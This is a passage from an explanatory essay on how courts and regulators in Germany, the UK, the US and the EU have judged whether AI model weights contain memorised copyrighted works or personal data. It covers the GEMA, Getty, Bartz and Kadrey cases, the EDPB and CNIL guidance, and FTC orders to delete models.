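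There are good reasons to place much of the burden on the company, which has the training data, the logs and the weights, and can decide to keep records before anyone asks for them. Requiring companies to document erasures would also make missing records more informative, by raising the documentation rate from something like 10% towards 90%. But a company could find it impossible to prove that data had been erased from the weights of an existing large model, even if it had honestly retrained the model. A rule requiring such proof might still be justified to discourage companies from using data without permission, but failing to meet it would be almost no evidence that the data was still there.

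The philosopher Michael Wreen points out that Irving Copi's well-known logic textbook treats a lack of proof in a criminal trial as grounds for a verdict of "not guilty", without claiming that it shows the person is innocent. Likewise, a ruling against a company that couldn't prove erasure may be fair, but nobody should later cite it as a finding that the model contains the data.

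## How courts and regulators have judged the evidence

Judges have to decide cases even when the evidence about a model is poor. Lemley and Cooper write that until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it trained on. Most lawsuits were about copying works for training or about a model's output. Then courts in London and Munich ruled on that question one week apart and reached opposite conclusions.

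### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its main evidence was output from ChatGPT. According to Förster (2026), the chatbot was told that it was an expert on song lyrics and asked for the words of a particular song. It produced lyrics identical or nearly identical to the originals. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular training texts and only reflect what they learned from the data as a whole.

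GEMA had to convince the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) that the model had memorised the lyrics. According to the editor's headnotes to the court's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), judges can establish this by comparing the original with the model's output from a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have reproduced them by chance.

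The court then held that memorised lyrics are a copy in law, because they are physically fixed in the model and a prompt can make them perceptible. German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works. According to Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court applied the exception to preparing the training data but not to the training itself. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that lyrics that remain in the finished model no longer serve any analysis.

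The evidence was good enough to show that the model had memorised these nine lyrics. The prompts contained little more than a title, and a long, almost word-for-word match is hard to explain as coincidence. Well-known lyrics also appear on many websites, so in theory a large model should memorise them. But the ruling doesn't show how many other lyrics the model had memorised.

According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. By the court's reasoning, an output filter would not be enough because the lyrics would still be in the weights. As of September 2026, an appeal was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

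The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. LG München I (2026) prohibited the company from copying five pieces of music and the chorus of a sixth, even for training in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song. The comparison is fair in that a copy doesn't have to be exact or readable without software, but less apt because a JPEG gives the same picture every time someone opens it, while a model may produce a memorised work only rarely.

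### Photographs in London

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith records that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty also dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which achieved most of what Getty wanted from that claim without changing the model's weights.

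The main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. Under English law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs. Getty did not claim that the model stored any of them.

The judge dismissed the claim. In passages quoted in *Copyright infringement and AI* (Sookman, 2025), she reasoned that an infringing copy must be a copy, so an article that has never contained one can't qualify. She relied on an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, in which an article was an infringing copy only while it contained the copied material.

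Her description of the model came from unchallenged expert evidence. Professor Brox calculated that one of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, nearly 64,000 times the size of the weights (3.44 gigabytes). He wrote that the weights therefore could not store all the training images.

That is correct, but it doesn't rule out storing some of them. The dataset, LAION-5B, lists about 5.85 billion images, which makes the average image about 38 kilobytes. A 3.44-gigabyte file that held nothing else would have room for about 90,000 images of that size. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), a group led by Nicholas Carlini recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, after focusing on images that appeared many times in the data. The court had no reason to consider this kind of evidence because, as Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability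 AI* notes, both sides agreed that the weights held no visual information from the training images.

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she calls the issue "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also wanted the court's order to state that Getty had abandoned its other claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so it is unlikely to settle whether the weights contain any photographs.

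### Why the results differ

| | Munich (OpenAI) | London |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's position on the weights | They contain the lyrics | They don't have to contain the photographs |
| Main evidence | Lyrics that ChatGPT produced | Unchallenged expert evidence that the weights don't store the training images |
| Legal question | Is a memorised work a reproduction? | Can a model that never contained a copy be an "infringing copy"? |
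| Answer | Yes | No |

The London and Munich courts describe models very differently, but they were answering different questions on different evidence. This weakens The Freelance's claim that the Munich court directly contradicted the London one. Both courts looked for a copy in the weights. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular photographs, the English judge would have had to decide whether those were copies, and she had already accepted that an "article" can be intangible. The Munich court would have had no memorisation to rule on if GEMA had conceded that the weights contained no lyrics.

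The facts probably mattered too. GEMA picked nine popular texts, while Getty's case covered millions of photographs, most of which the model can't have memorised.

The English and Munich courts may still disagree about the law. The English judge called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. OpenAI made much the same argument in Munich and lost, because the court thought learned patterns can contain a copy. An English court would have to decide that question if a claimant brought evidence of memorised images.

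The EU's highest court may soon rule on a related issue in a Hungarian publisher's case about news articles and Google's Gemini. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing responses. The adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court, and liability for a response doesn't depend on whether its words came from the model's weights or a web search.

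### Two American rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted AI companies' defence that training on books without permission was fair use, which permits some unauthorised copying. The company has to prove this defence, but authors can still lose if they present too little evidence of harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Judge William Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. For the purposes of the ruling, he assumed that the trained models kept compressed copies of the books. He still ruled for Anthropic on training, so the ruling is not a finding that the models hadn't memorised the books. He ruled against Anthropic on the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library. The company later settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy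 the pirated files, but the settlement didn't require it to delete any model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the experts tested the models' outputs. Even with prompts designed to bring out training text, Meta's Llama models produced no more than 50 words of any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that this was too little to harm the market for the books. Lemley and Cooper note that he stressed how little evidence of market effects the authors had presented. Chhabria wrote that the ruling did not make Meta's use of the books lawful in general, because these authors had made the wrong arguments and hadn't built the necessary record.

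A model can have memorised a lot of text even if its output is limited to 50 words. Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs, wrote *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly a third of that book, which a test of outputs could easily miss.

Some authors and artists have argued that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work it trained on. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have generally rejected this argument. It equates influence with copying, so these rulings, too, leave open whether a model has memorised any particular work. As of 2026, no American court had decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it.

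### Is a memorised work a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann say that the weights of a model that has memorised a work are a copy of that work. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A compressed file on a disk meets that definition although it looks like meaningless numbers, and they argue that the weights do too. On their view, extracting the work reveals a copy that already existed.

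One objection to comparing a model with a compressed file is that the file needs only the right software, whereas a model may also need a long piece of the original as a prompt and thousands of tries. This makes it unclear how much of the result comes from the weights. Treating the weights as a copy also requires a threshold for how much of a work they must contain. And if every memorised work makes the weights an unlawful copy, a court could order a company to destroy a model over text that no ordinary user would see.

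Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to avoid that result by treating a model as a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. This is a prediction about how judges will rule, so Cooper can consistently hold both positions. He and Lemley call the outcome unsatisfying as policy, and they disclose that Lemley used to represent the defendants in some of these cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

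A test based on ease of extraction is problematic because ease depends on more than the weights. GPT-4o, for example, already held long passages of the novel *Coraline* but recited them only after further training. Under such a test, the model could have become a copy of the novel when someone discovered how to extract the text. A company could also stop a model from counting as a copy by training it to refuse, though a skilled user could reverse this if the weights were public.

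GEMA's case would have the same result on either view, because a simple question was enough to get the lyrics. The views differ on a book that a model has memorised but seldom produces, and on what counts as erasure. If the test is whether the work can be extracted, reliable suppression might be enough, though someone would have to decide how reliable it must be. If the memorised work is itself the copy, the developer has to remove it from the weights.

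### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law covers information about identifiable people. If a model contains no such information, nobody has a right to have their data erased from its weights, even if their data was used to train it.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models in general do not store personal data. It reasoned that a model holds fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, with no entry for any individual. It also thought that attacks on the weights could take too much effort to count as a realistic way of identifying people. On this view, people could still exercise their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

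The argument about fragments rests on a confusion between format and content, since a model can hold someone's phone number without having an entry for that person. The argument about effort is better, because most people who appear once in a huge dataset probably can't be identified from the weights. But that is only a reason to think many people's data is safe in a particular model, and Hamburg's thesis was about all large language models.

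The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people whose data went into it, and very unlikely that anyone could extract their data by querying it.

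An authority has to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. It can ask for evidence such as how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether training used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood extraction attacks and membership tests. The burden is on the developer, unlike in the copyright cases. According to datenrecht.ch, companies have extensive duties to check and document their models. If the documents don't support a claim of anonymity, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

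The Board did not set a numerical limit for "very unlikely" or say how good a test must be before its failure to extract data counts as evidence. A developer could therefore submit a thousand failed attempts from a test that would rarely extract data even if the model had kept it.

The French authority, CNIL, published more practical guidance in 2025. CNIL expects developers to test whether attackers can recover personal data from a model before they treat it as anonymous. If a model isn't anonymous and retraining it would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts other measures, such as output filters. In September that year, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about pseudonymised records that the same data may be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on what other information each has. As with the missing salary, a model might therefore reveal someone's data only to people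 who already know enough about that person.

### What happens to erasure requests

Companies generally respond to an erasure request by deleting the stored data and leaving it out of future training, but they don't usually retrain existing models. Anthropic says that when users withdraw permission to train on their chats, it stops using the chats for new training runs, but they remain part of any training already under way and of models already trained.

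Requests about a chatbot's answers usually lead to filtering. In 2024, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Austrian authority about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date but could block answers that mentioned the person's name, which would also have blocked all other information about them. The wrong date may never have been in the training data, so deleting source records might not have helped either.

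Leaving data out of future training eventually removes it from the service if the company trains the next model from scratch and retires the old one. How long that takes depends on the company's release schedule. It also doesn't remove the data from copies of the old model held elsewhere. The High Court of Justice recorded that by December 2025 all the versions of Stable Diffusion in Getty's case had been retired, but people had been able to download the weights for years.

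### Orders to delete whole models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models along with the data behind them. In 2021, the photo app maker Everalbum settled a complaint that it had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting the photographs of people who closed their accounts. It had to delete the data and any models or algorithms developed with users' photographs. The weight-loss company WW International accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted one in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

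The FTC aimed to stop companies from keeping what they had gained by breaking the law, so it had to show only that they had used the data to build these models, not that any of the models had memorised a face or a child's record. That standard corresponds to influence, the weakest sense of retention and the easiest to establish from a company's own files. All three orders came from settlements, so no court tested the reasoning at trial.

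Deleting the model also avoids having to remove one item from its weights. But it destroys everything else the model learned, a much greater loss for a general-purpose language model than for a photo app's face recogniser. *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. In Europe, the EDPB's opinion allows authorities to order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model if milder measures aren't enough.

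Even then, someone has to check that the company has deleted every copy. The order against Everalbum relied on a written statement from the company, sworn under penalty of perjury.
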